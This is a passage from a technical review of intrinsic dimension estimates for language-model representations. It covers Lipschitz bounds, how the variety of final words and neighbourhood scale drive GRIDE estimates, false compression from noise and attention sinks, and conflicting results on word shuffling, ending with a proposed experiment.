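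Their theorem is about Lipschitz maps, which multiply the distance between any two points by at most some fixed factor *L*. Such a map can lower the dimension, for example by squashing a surface into a curve, but it can never raise it. Every point within *r* of *x* ends up within *Lr* of the image of *x*, so the ball of radius *Lr* around the image holds at least as much probability as the original ball. If the original ball held a probability of about *r^d*, a ball of radius *s* around the image holds at least about (*s*/*L*)^*d*. The constant *L* drops out in the limit as *s* goes to zero, so the new dimension is at most *d*.

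Nearly all components of a neural network are Lipschitz if the weights are finite and the network involves no randomness. Attention, which lets a token's representation draw on those of earlier tokens, is a partial exception. Its standard form is not Lipschitz over unbounded inputs, but it is Lipschitz on any bounded set, so the theorem holds there.

True ID should therefore stay level or fall from each layer to the next, yet estimates usually rise in the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer confirmed the rise with 10,000 WikiText prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, using GRIDE on the last token's representation. Estimates also rose in image networks, even when each class of image was measured separately, so the rise does not come from mixing several separate shapes. A constant bias would not change whether the curve rises or falls, so it cannot explain the rise either. Schulte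 and Rügamer conclude that the estimates do not track true ID "not even in a relative sense".

### Does the theorem cover last tokens?

The argument is sound for image networks because each layer computes its representation of an image from the previous layer's representation of the same image. In language models, the last token's representation also depends on the other tokens, so the argument is incomplete for them.

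In an idealised case, every text has two tokens. The first carries a number between 0 and 1, and the second is always the same word. In the bottom layer, the second token's representation is the same for every text, so the set of these representations has dimension 0. If the next layer copies the number into that representation, the points spread out along a line and the dimension becomes 1. The theorem still holds because it limits the dimension of both tokens' representations taken together, which is 1 in both layers. The ID of last-token representations can therefore really rise as they incorporate more context.

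Schulte and Rügamer have another argument that avoids this gap. Because text is discrete, its representations have a strict dimension of 0 in every layer, whatever the model or corpus. But researchers who compare the ID of two corpora aren't trying to estimate this strict dimension.

A more useful target is the number of directions in which points vary at the distances the data can resolve, and a Lipschitz map can raise this number. Suppose 1,000 points are scattered over a strip 1 unit long and 0.0001 wide. Successive points are about 0.001 apart, ten times the width, so an estimator returns roughly 1. If a layer makes the strip 10,000 times as wide, the same points fill a square and the estimate is about 2. The strict dimension is 2 in both cases, so the estimate doesn't track it, but the estimate does reflect that variation across the strip has grown from negligible to as large as variation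 along it.

Schulte and Rügamer suggest that future estimators should, at minimum, give values that do not increase across Lipschitz layers. This is a fair test of strict dimension in an image network, but when applied to last-token representations it could reject an estimator for detecting a real increase.

### What drives the reported values

Schulte and Rügamer then looked for what causes the rise. In all three language models, the distances between neighbouring representations grew over the layers, and in the early layers the distance to the nearest neighbour grew by about as much as the distance to the 64th. Adding the same amount to both distances moves their ratio towards 1, which raises the estimate. If a point's two nearest neighbours are 1.0 and 1.1 away, the ratio μ is 1.10 and the point's own estimate, 1/ln μ, is 10.5. Adding 1 to both distances gives 2.0 and 2.1, a ratio of 1.05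 and an estimate of 20.5.

They ruled out the number of coordinates as the cause, since it is 4,096 in every layer. The average cosine similarity between representations also stayed around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia. The length of the representations (their distance from the origin) did grow in step with the distances between neighbours. But length can't be the whole explanation, because scaling all the representations equally leaves the ratios unchanged, so the expansion has to be uneven to change them.

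This led them to compute the entropy of the variance shares, which is the logarithm of the effective rank. It rose strongly in the early layers and fell in the later ones, much like the GRIDE estimates. They now think ID estimates reflect how widely variance is spread over linear directions, and they recommend reporting entropy alongside ID.

The two curves have similar shapes over the layers, but the similarity may not hold for comparisons between texts. Lee and colleagues found that shuffling raised linear dimension and lowered ID, although they measured linear dimension with a 99% threshold rather than entropy. The mechanism also weakens the usual interpretation less than it appears to, because a growing number of directions is one possible cause of the observed pattern. If representations gain independent variation in many new directions, every squared distance increases by about the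 same amount, and the ratios between distances move towards 1.

TwoNN and MLE are also biased. When Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points at a time from balls of known dimension, both estimates fell further below the true dimension as it increased. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, correct for this by simulating points in each candidate dimension and picking the dimension whose simulated points best match the data. In four image networks, their corrected estimates still rose and then fell across the layers, so underestimation alone probably does not cause this pattern.

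The level of their estimates was much less stable. Requiring the average angle between neighbours to match that of the simulated points typically changed the estimate at the peak by 100 to 214 dimensions, depending on the network. Large differences in the points' distances from the centre can cause such discrepancies. For simulated data with such differences and a dimension of 70, one version of the method returned 22.8, but it returned 71.9 after the researchers removed the differences.

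Absolute values of ID are therefore unreliable. Comparisons between layers are weak evidence about strict dimension, although a rise in ID may show that the last-token representations contain more information from the context. The theorem doesn't predict which of two corpora will have the higher ID at the same layer, so it can't contradict the result. The bias could still distort the comparison, because the bias depends on the true dimension and on how the points are spread, and both may differ between the corpora. A correlation between estimated ID and perplexity still holds even if the estimate doesn't measure dimension.

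### How final words change the estimate

Osman and colleagues tested a more specific source of error. They took passages of four consecutive sentences from Wikipedia and cut each one off at a noun in the fourth sentence, so that the noun was the last token. They built eleven sets of 10,000 passages. In one set, every passage ended in the same noun. The others had from 25 to 10,000 distinct final nouns, with each noun in a set ending the same number of passages. The preceding sentences varied freely in every set.

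They ran the passages mainly through Qwen3-8B, and also through Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, DeepSeek 7B and four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They applied GRIDE with *k* equal to 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512. Their *k* refers to the farther of the two neighbours that GRIDE compares, and *k*/2 to the nearer, so their *k* of 128 corresponds to a *k* of 64 in the earlier sections.

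Their explanation of the results starts from one assumption, that representations of the same noun in different contexts lie closer together than representations of different nouns. With *N* passages and *n* distinct nouns, each noun ends *m* = *N*/*n* passages, so any passage has *m* − 1 others with the same final noun. While *k* is less than *m*, both of the neighbours that GRIDE compares can end in that noun. Once *k* reaches *m*, there are too few such passages, and the farther neighbour must end in a different noun. The transition therefore begins at *m* = *k*, which means

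$$n = \frac{N}{k}$$

It is complete with twice as many nouns, because the nearer neighbour must then also end in a different noun. Here is the case with 10,000 passages and *k* = 100.

| Distinct nouns | Passages per noun | 50th neighbour | 100th neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | same noun | same noun |
| 100 | 100 | same noun | different noun |
| 200 | 50 | different noun | different noun |

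With 50 distinct nouns, the estimate describes how the representation of a single noun varies with its context, which Osman and colleagues call the local regime. With 200, it describes how the representations of different nouns lie relative to one another, which they call the global regime. Estimates begin to mix the two at 100 nouns.

The formula has no adjustable parameters, and it predicted the transition correctly at all six scales. When Osman and colleagues plotted ID against *k*/*m*, the curves for different scales nearly coincided in Qwen3-8B, with a little more scatter in the last layer. The transition also came at the predicted point in the seven other models, and it did so with MLE instead of GRIDE and with a mixture of nouns, verbs, adjectives and other words.

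They checked the clustering assumption directly by counting how many of a passage's *m* − 1 nearest neighbours ended in the same noun. In the early and middle layers, nearly all did. In the last layers, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied sets, still far above chance.

Below the transition, adding distinct nouns lowers the estimate. Osman and colleagues conjecture that this happens because each noun then has fewer passages, which show fewer of the ways its representation can vary. This would fit the 2023 finding that most estimates rise with sample size, since each noun's cluster is in effect a small sample. Above the transition, adding nouns raises the estimate, presumably because the nouns spread out in more independent directions. The increase soon levels off. At *k* = 512, at least 99.4% of the neighbours end in a different noun with 2,500 nouns and at least 99.8%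 with 5,000, so the two estimates are nearly the same.

TwoNN should behave differently from GRIDE at these scales, because it uses distances only to each point's two nearest neighbours. By the same argument, its transition should start at 5,000 distinct words in a sample of 10,000. Unless nearly every text ends in a different word, TwoNN should mostly measure variation within words. Osman and colleagues did not test a scale that small.

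### Comparing texts with different vocabularies

An unmatched comparison can be misleading. In Qwen3-8B at *k* = 128, Osman and colleagues first compared 10,000 passages ending in nouns with 10,000 ending in prepositions, and the nouns had a considerably higher ID in nearly every layer. But there were more than 2,600 distinct nouns and only about 43 prepositions, and the transition at this scale comes at 78 distinct words. The noun estimate therefore described differences between words, while the preposition estimate mostly described variation between uses of the same word.

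They then used 25 nouns and 25 prepositions, with 400 passages for each word, and prepositions now had the higher ID. This matched comparison shows that a typical preposition's representation varies in more directions across contexts than a typical noun's, but not whether prepositions as a class occupy more dimensions than nouns do. That would require a comparison in the global regime, which should be possible even with 43 prepositions at *k* = 512, if each ends about the same number of passages.

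Other findings about word classes need the same check. *Linguistic Profiling of Transformer Embedding Geometry* (Domenichelli, Brunato and Dell'Orletta, 2026) reports that nouns, verbs and other open-class words occupy higher-dimensional regions than short function words in BERT and GPT-2. The paper attributes the difference partly to semantic richness, but open classes also contain far more distinct words.

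*The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (Vallisa, Ravenda et al., 2026) estimated the ID of each word class within single documents. Across four models, the ID of function words tended to peak in earlier layers than that of content words, and it also fell sooner. Comparing the layers where the peaks occur avoids relying on their height. But a document of 1,200 words may contain dozens of copies of "the" and only one or two of most nouns, so the difference in repetition remains and could affect the curves.

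The problem also affects whole corpora. In a corpus of complete sentences, almost every sentence may end in a full stop or question mark, while passages cut to a fixed length can end in thousands of different tokens. Two corpora with the same total vocabulary can differ greatly in their final tokens, so controlling for total vocabulary, the count used in the 2023 study, does not remove the effect.

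In natural text, a passage's nearest neighbours also depend on how common its last word is. About one English word in twenty is "the", so if 10,000 passages stop at random points, around 500 end in it, and all 64 nearest neighbours of such a passage may end in "the" too. If a word ends only five passages, at least 60 of the 64 neighbours of each must end in a different word. A single estimate for the corpus averages over both cases, in proportions that depend on word frequency.

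Two models can be in different regimes even on identical passages if the researchers use different scales. When comparing five models, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues sometimes used the 16th and 32nd neighbours for OPT and the 128th and 256th for Mistral. Suppose that 100 passages end in the same word, and that both models place them closer to each other than to any other passage. For each of these passages, both neighbours used for OPT would end in that word, but neither of those used for Mistral would. This is another reason to doubt the weak negative correlation between surprisal and maximum ID across models.

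Osman and colleagues argue that researchers can compare ID estimates directly when both are in the same regime, and that they can check this using the formula and the share of same-word neighbours. But the number of distinct words still affects ID within each regime, so it is safer to match both the number of final words and their frequencies. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* comes close to this standard. Even in its ambiguity dataset, where endings vary more than in the others, the two sentences of each pair have the same ending. Its conclusions also depend on differences between matched curves rather than on absolute values.

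Osman and colleagues also found the peak in the middle layers in both regimes and at every scale, which they take as evidence that it is a real property of how networks organise representations. This is good evidence that final words do not create the peak, but it does not address the objection from Schulte and Rügamer, who accept that the pattern is consistent and dispute only that it shows dimension. Samples at the transition had another, sharper peak in the last layers, which Osman and colleagues attribute to the estimates passing from the local regime to the global one as the clusters loosen. Researchers using a single scale could easily mistake such a peak for a further stage of processing.

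All the passages came from English Wikipedia, and representations might also cluster for reasons other than final words. Osman and colleagues suggest that specialised text may form tighter clusters than general text, which could move a corpus from one regime to the other even if the number of final words stayed the same.

### False compression

Measures based on variance can also make representations look more compressed than they are. Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Hacking*, studied a score that is high when representations occupy a small volume:

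$$C = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{d} \ln \lambda_d$$

The λs are again the variances along the PCA directions. A few dominant directions hold most of the meaningful variation, but the many weak directions, where noise dominates, make the score *C* misleading. Suppose that 10 directions have a variance of 1 and the other 4,086 have a variance of one millionth. The strong directions contribute nothing to *C*, and the weak ones contribute 6.9 each, about 28,000 in total. If the weak directions had a variance of one ten-thousandth instead, *C* would drop by a third, even though the strong directions had not changed.

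Across 18 models from three families, this score had a rank correlation of only 0.445 with average benchmark performance. Zang and colleagues then raised the small variances by replacing each λ with 0.1λ plus 0.9 times the largest variance, and the correlation rose to 0.965. Every corrected variance therefore lies between 90% and 100% of the largest one, so the new score depends almost entirely on the largest variance and the number of coordinates. It may predict performance well, but it barely measures how the models use the other directions.

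A single dominant direction can produce false compression in a different measure, the entropy of the variance shares. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces low entropy in the middle layers to the special token that marks the beginning of a text, whose representation can become thousands of times longer. For example, 999 token representations of length 1, all at right angles to one another, have an entropy of about 10 bits. Adding one representation of length 1,000 in a new direction reduces the entropy to about 0.02 bits, because it accounts for 99.9% of the total squared length.

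An intervention supports this explanation. In Llama 3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed one component's contribution to the beginning token in the first layer, which kept the token's representation from growing. Entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02 bits.

The distant beginning token barely affects neighbour-based ID estimates, because it is almost never among another token's nearest neighbours. Corpus-level estimates exclude it, as do the entropies that Schulte and Rügamer calculated from last tokens. But a prompt-level study that adds entropy should exclude the beginning token first, since the result may otherwise describe that token instead of the text.

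## Why does shuffling words raise dimension in some studies and lower it in others?

The direction seems to depend mainly on which points researchers measure. Shuffling raises the intrinsic dimension of all the tokens in a single text, but lowers the intrinsic dimension of last tokens taken from many short texts. However, Cheng and colleagues also used last tokens in 2023 and found a small, unexplained rise.

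Shuffled text is much harder to predict, so if ID simply followed perplexity, shuffling would always raise it. The main results are split evenly.

| Study | Points | Text length | Order randomised within | Estimator | ID after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues (2023) | Last token of each text | Whole texts, varying | Each text | ESS | Rises slightly |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | All tokens of one text | 1,024 tokens | Each text | GRIDE | Rises |
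| Cheng, Doimo and colleagues | Last token of each passage | 20 tokens | The whole corpus | GRIDE | Falls |
| Lee and colleagues | Last token of each sentence | 17 words | Each sentence | TwoNN | Falls |

### What each team shuffled

Cheng and colleagues scrambled text in three ways in 2023, and each preserves something different. The permuted version puts a text's own tokens in random order. A permuted article about warships still contains "hull" and "torpedo", so a model can probably identify its topic. The swapped version replaces each token in the vocabulary with a fixed substitute, which keeps the pattern of repetition but turns the text into nonsense. The random version keeps only the number of texts, their lengths and the size of the vocabulary.

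On WikiText, the original text had the lowest ID and perplexity. Both were higher for the permuted version, though ID only slightly, and highest for the swapped and random versions, which differed little from each other. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model's geometric compression depends largely on which words occur together, and less on complex syntax.

Viswanathan and colleagues varied the degree of shuffling by cutting a 1,024-token prompt into equal blocks of 256, 64, 16, 4 or 1 token and putting the blocks in random order. They compared the shuffled and original texts using BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences two texts share. On 50 prompts, BLEU was 0.99 with blocks of 256 tokens, 0.86 with 16, 0.42 with 4 and 0.03 with single tokens. In Llama 3 8B, the ID peak of an example prompt, a scientific paper, grew as the blocks got smaller. Full shuffling also raised the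 average ID of all 2,244 prompts, whether estimated with GRIDE, ESS or TLE. Replacing words with random ones raised prompt-level ID as well.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues shuffled the tokens across each whole corpus before cutting it into passages. Each shuffled passage combines 20 words from unrelated places and has no topic, whereas shuffling within a single text keeps its topic words. ID stayed low at every layer in all five models, and the usual peak was missing or much smaller. Untrained models given normal text also had no peak. The team infers that the peak depends on meaningful linguistic processing.

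The neighbourhood scale, *k*, often differed between normal and shuffled text, which could distort the comparison. For Llama on BookCorpus, for example, *k* was 32 for normal passages and 128 for shuffled ones. But for OPT and Pythia on the same corpus, *k* was the same for both, and normal text still had the higher peak. The difference in scale therefore can't be the only reason shuffling lowered dimension.

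Lee and colleagues shuffled the words within each of their artificial sentences, keeping each sentence's length and words the same. ID fell with both MLE and TwoNN, while linear dimension rose. In the 2023 study, PCA gave the same dimension for original, permuted and swapped WikiText, and a higher one only for random tokens. The two teams count PCA directions differently, so these linear results don't necessarily conflict.

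### One text or many

Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the difference between corpus-level and prompt-level ID, which shuffling could easily affect in different ways.

They tested this by repeating the last-token measurement on their own data. They took a 20-token window from the middle of each of the 2,244 prompts, shuffled the tokens within each window, and estimated the ID of the last tokens in Llama. This time the shuffled text had the lower peak, so the same model and source texts can give either a rise or a fall. Shuffling can also lower ID without mixing words from across a corpus, since every window kept its own words. The test's one flaw is that it changed text length along with the choice of points, since the prompts had 1,024 tokens and the windows had 20.

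Du and Tanaka-Ishii measured correlation dimension within single books and found that it roughly doubled when they shuffled the words, which agrees with the prompt-level result.

Viswanathan and colleagues' explanation for the difference is less convincing than their test. In the main text, they cite earlier work suggesting that representations with shared meaning have a lower ID. The tokens of a coherent prompt share meaning, so shuffling them should raise their ID. Last tokens from different prompts share little meaning, which the team says inflates corpus-level ID to around 40, compared with about 10 within a prompt. This may explain why corpus-level ID is higher, but it doesn't explain why shuffling lowers it, because the last tokens come from different prompts whether or not the words are shuffled. If less shared meaning raises ID, shuffling should raise corpus-level ID too.

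In an appendix, they argue the reverse for last tokens, saying that those from shuffled text have lower ID because they are "less likely to share semantic content". They therefore claim in one passage that shared meaning lowers ID and in the other that it raises ID. In the same appendix, they attribute the prompt-level rise to the correlation between ID and loss, since shuffling increases the loss. But shuffling also increases the loss for 20-token windows, and their ID falls.

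Two mechanisms would explain the results without this contradiction. Within a text, shuffling breaks up repeated phrases. If a paper uses the phrase "magnetic field" thirty times, the thirty copies of "field" all follow the same word and probably have similar representations. After shuffling, they follow different words, so their representations should spread out in more directions. This fits the finding by Pedashenko and colleagues that texts with more varied two-word sequences have a higher prompt-level ID. The explanation is still a conjecture, but one could test it by replacing each distinct token in a prompt with a fixed substitute, as in the swapped corpora, which would destroy the meaning but keep every repetition. If ID rose as much as it does after shuffling, broken repetition could not be the main cause.

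When dimension is measured across texts, Lee and colleagues' explanation is more plausible. They suggest that a model can't combine shuffled words into a meaning, so its representations of the last tokens of shuffled sentences vary in fewer directions.

However, this explanation does not cover random text. A model can extract even less meaning from random tokens than from permuted ones, but the random version of WikiText had about the highest ID of the four versions in the 2023 study.

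### The rise in the 2023 study

The 2023 result is unlikely to be a peculiarity of the model, because the studies by Cheng and colleagues and by Cheng, Doimo and colleagues both tested OPT-6.7b. Both also included WikiText and used last tokens. The earlier evidence that destroying structure raises ID in OPT therefore applies only to some ways of preparing the text.

The choice of estimator is the explanation with the most evidence against it. The 2023 study used ESS for its main results, but nearly all the other neighbour-based estimators gave the same order for the four WikiText versions in all three sizes of OPT. These included TwoNN and a version of MLE, the two methods with which Lee and colleagues found that shuffling lowered dimension. With GRIDE, shuffling raised dimension within prompts and lowered it across passages. No estimator seems to produce only rises or only falls. However,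 nobody has applied GRIDE to the 2023 texts, or ESS to last tokens from short shuffled passages.

How a study summarises ID across layers could matter more. Suppose that normal text has IDs of 20, 40 and 20 in the early, middle and late layers, and shuffled text has 45, 15 and 15. Shuffling then raises the maximum from 40 to 45, even though it lowers the mean from 27 to 25 and removes the middle peak. The 2023 study compared maxima, so a rise in a few layers could have hidden a fall elsewhere. The choice of summary can't explain the fall in the later study, because shuffled text had a low ID at every layer there, and so a low maximum too.

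In 2023, Cheng and colleagues found fairly flat ID curves for most datasets. Shuffling lowered ID in the later study largely by removing a peak, so the lack of a peak in the 2023 study would explain why ID didn't fall much there, but not why it rose. The peak may have been missing because of where the representations were taken. The 2023 study describes taking them after layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, while the later study took them from the running total that each layer adds to. Nobody has tested whether this difference affects the result of shuffling.

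The evidence on text length is incomplete. Lee and colleagues found that shuffling barely changed the ID of five-word sentences, but lowered it more as sentences grew to 17 words. If this trend continued, shuffling would lower the ID of whole articles even more, rather than raise it. But only three words vary in the five-word sentences, so their ID may already be too low to fall much further. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues don't specify whether their check with 128-token passages included shuffled text.

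Shuffling may affect long texts differently because their topic is still recognizable afterward. Hundreds of words about warships, in any order, indicate the subject much better than 20 do. The last-token representations of long shuffled texts could therefore still vary with topic, which would limit the fall in dimension. This is also a conjecture, and by itself it could explain a smaller fall but not a rise.

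### Which words come last

Shuffling can also change the variety of final words, which affects ID by itself. In the study by Lee and colleagues, this may exaggerate the fall. Each of the 50 job names ends about 200 of the 10,000 coherent sentences. After shuffling, any of the 17 positions can supply the last word, so a typical word from one of the lists ends only

$$\frac{10{,}000}{17 \times 50} \approx 12$$

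sentences. Even 12 sentences are enough for both of the neighbours that TwoNN uses to end in the same word. In this local regime, Osman and colleagues found that fewer texts per word meant a lower ID, although they tested only larger neighbourhoods. The same calculation gives 40 sentences per word for the five-word grammar. The change in final words is thus smaller in short sentences, which could contribute to the growth of the gap with length.

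Differences in the final words can't explain the other drops in ID as easily. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues cut normal passages at arbitrary points, so their last words should have nearly the same frequencies as those of the shuffled passages. The same is true of the 20-token windows that Viswanathan and colleagues used. Shuffling still lowered ID in both studies.

In the 2023 study, whole texts probably end mostly in full stops or similar marks, whereas permuted texts can end in any of their tokens. Permuting therefore makes the last tokens much more varied, which could raise or lower ID.

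The swapped corpus is a better test because replacing each token with a fixed substitute doesn't change the variety of last tokens. If 10,000 texts end in a full stop, their swapped versions all end in whatever token replaced it. ID still rose more than it did after permutation, so something other than the number of different last tokens must have raised it.

Rare tokens may be one reason dimension rises. Pedashenko and colleagues cite research in which rare tokens had higher-dimensional neighbourhoods than common ones. A random substitute for a common word is usually a rare token, so both the swapped and the random corpora consist largely of tokens that seldom appeared in the model's training data. That could explain why their IDs were similarly high, but not why permuted text showed a smaller rise, since permuting leaves every token as frequent as before.

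### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The best place to start is OPT-6.7b on WikiText, where the two last-token studies disagree. One could choose 10,000 articles, pick an arbitrary word well into each, and extract the 20, 128 and 1,024 tokens that end with it. The final words would then be the same at all three lengths.

Each passage would have a normal version and two shuffled ones. The first would shuffle all tokens except the last within the passage. The second would swap those tokens with others from across the corpus, which also removes the topic. The last token would stay in place in both, so shuffling could not change the variety of final tokens. ESS, TwoNN and GRIDE at a fixed scale would estimate the dimension at every layer, and the model's surprisal would measure how much harder each shuffled version is to predict.

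A further set of 1,024-token passages would end in full stops, as whole texts often do. Researchers would shuffle these within each passage twice, once with the full stop fixed and once with it free to move. The main outcomes would have different explanations:

| Result for last-token ID | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Shuffling within passages lowers ID at 20 tokens and raises it at 1,024 | Text length |
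| At 1,024 tokens, ID falls only when words come from the whole corpus | Surviving topic words |
| ID rises only when the full stop can move | Change in final words |
| The maximum over layers rises while most layers fall | Summary of the layers |
| Estimators disagree on the same passages | Choice of estimator |

The 1,024-token passages would also allow a cleaner test of Viswanathan and colleagues' account, because a single run of the model gives representations of both the last token of each passage and all its other tokens. If shuffling lowered the ID of the last tokens and raised the ID within the passages, text length could not explain the opposite effects.
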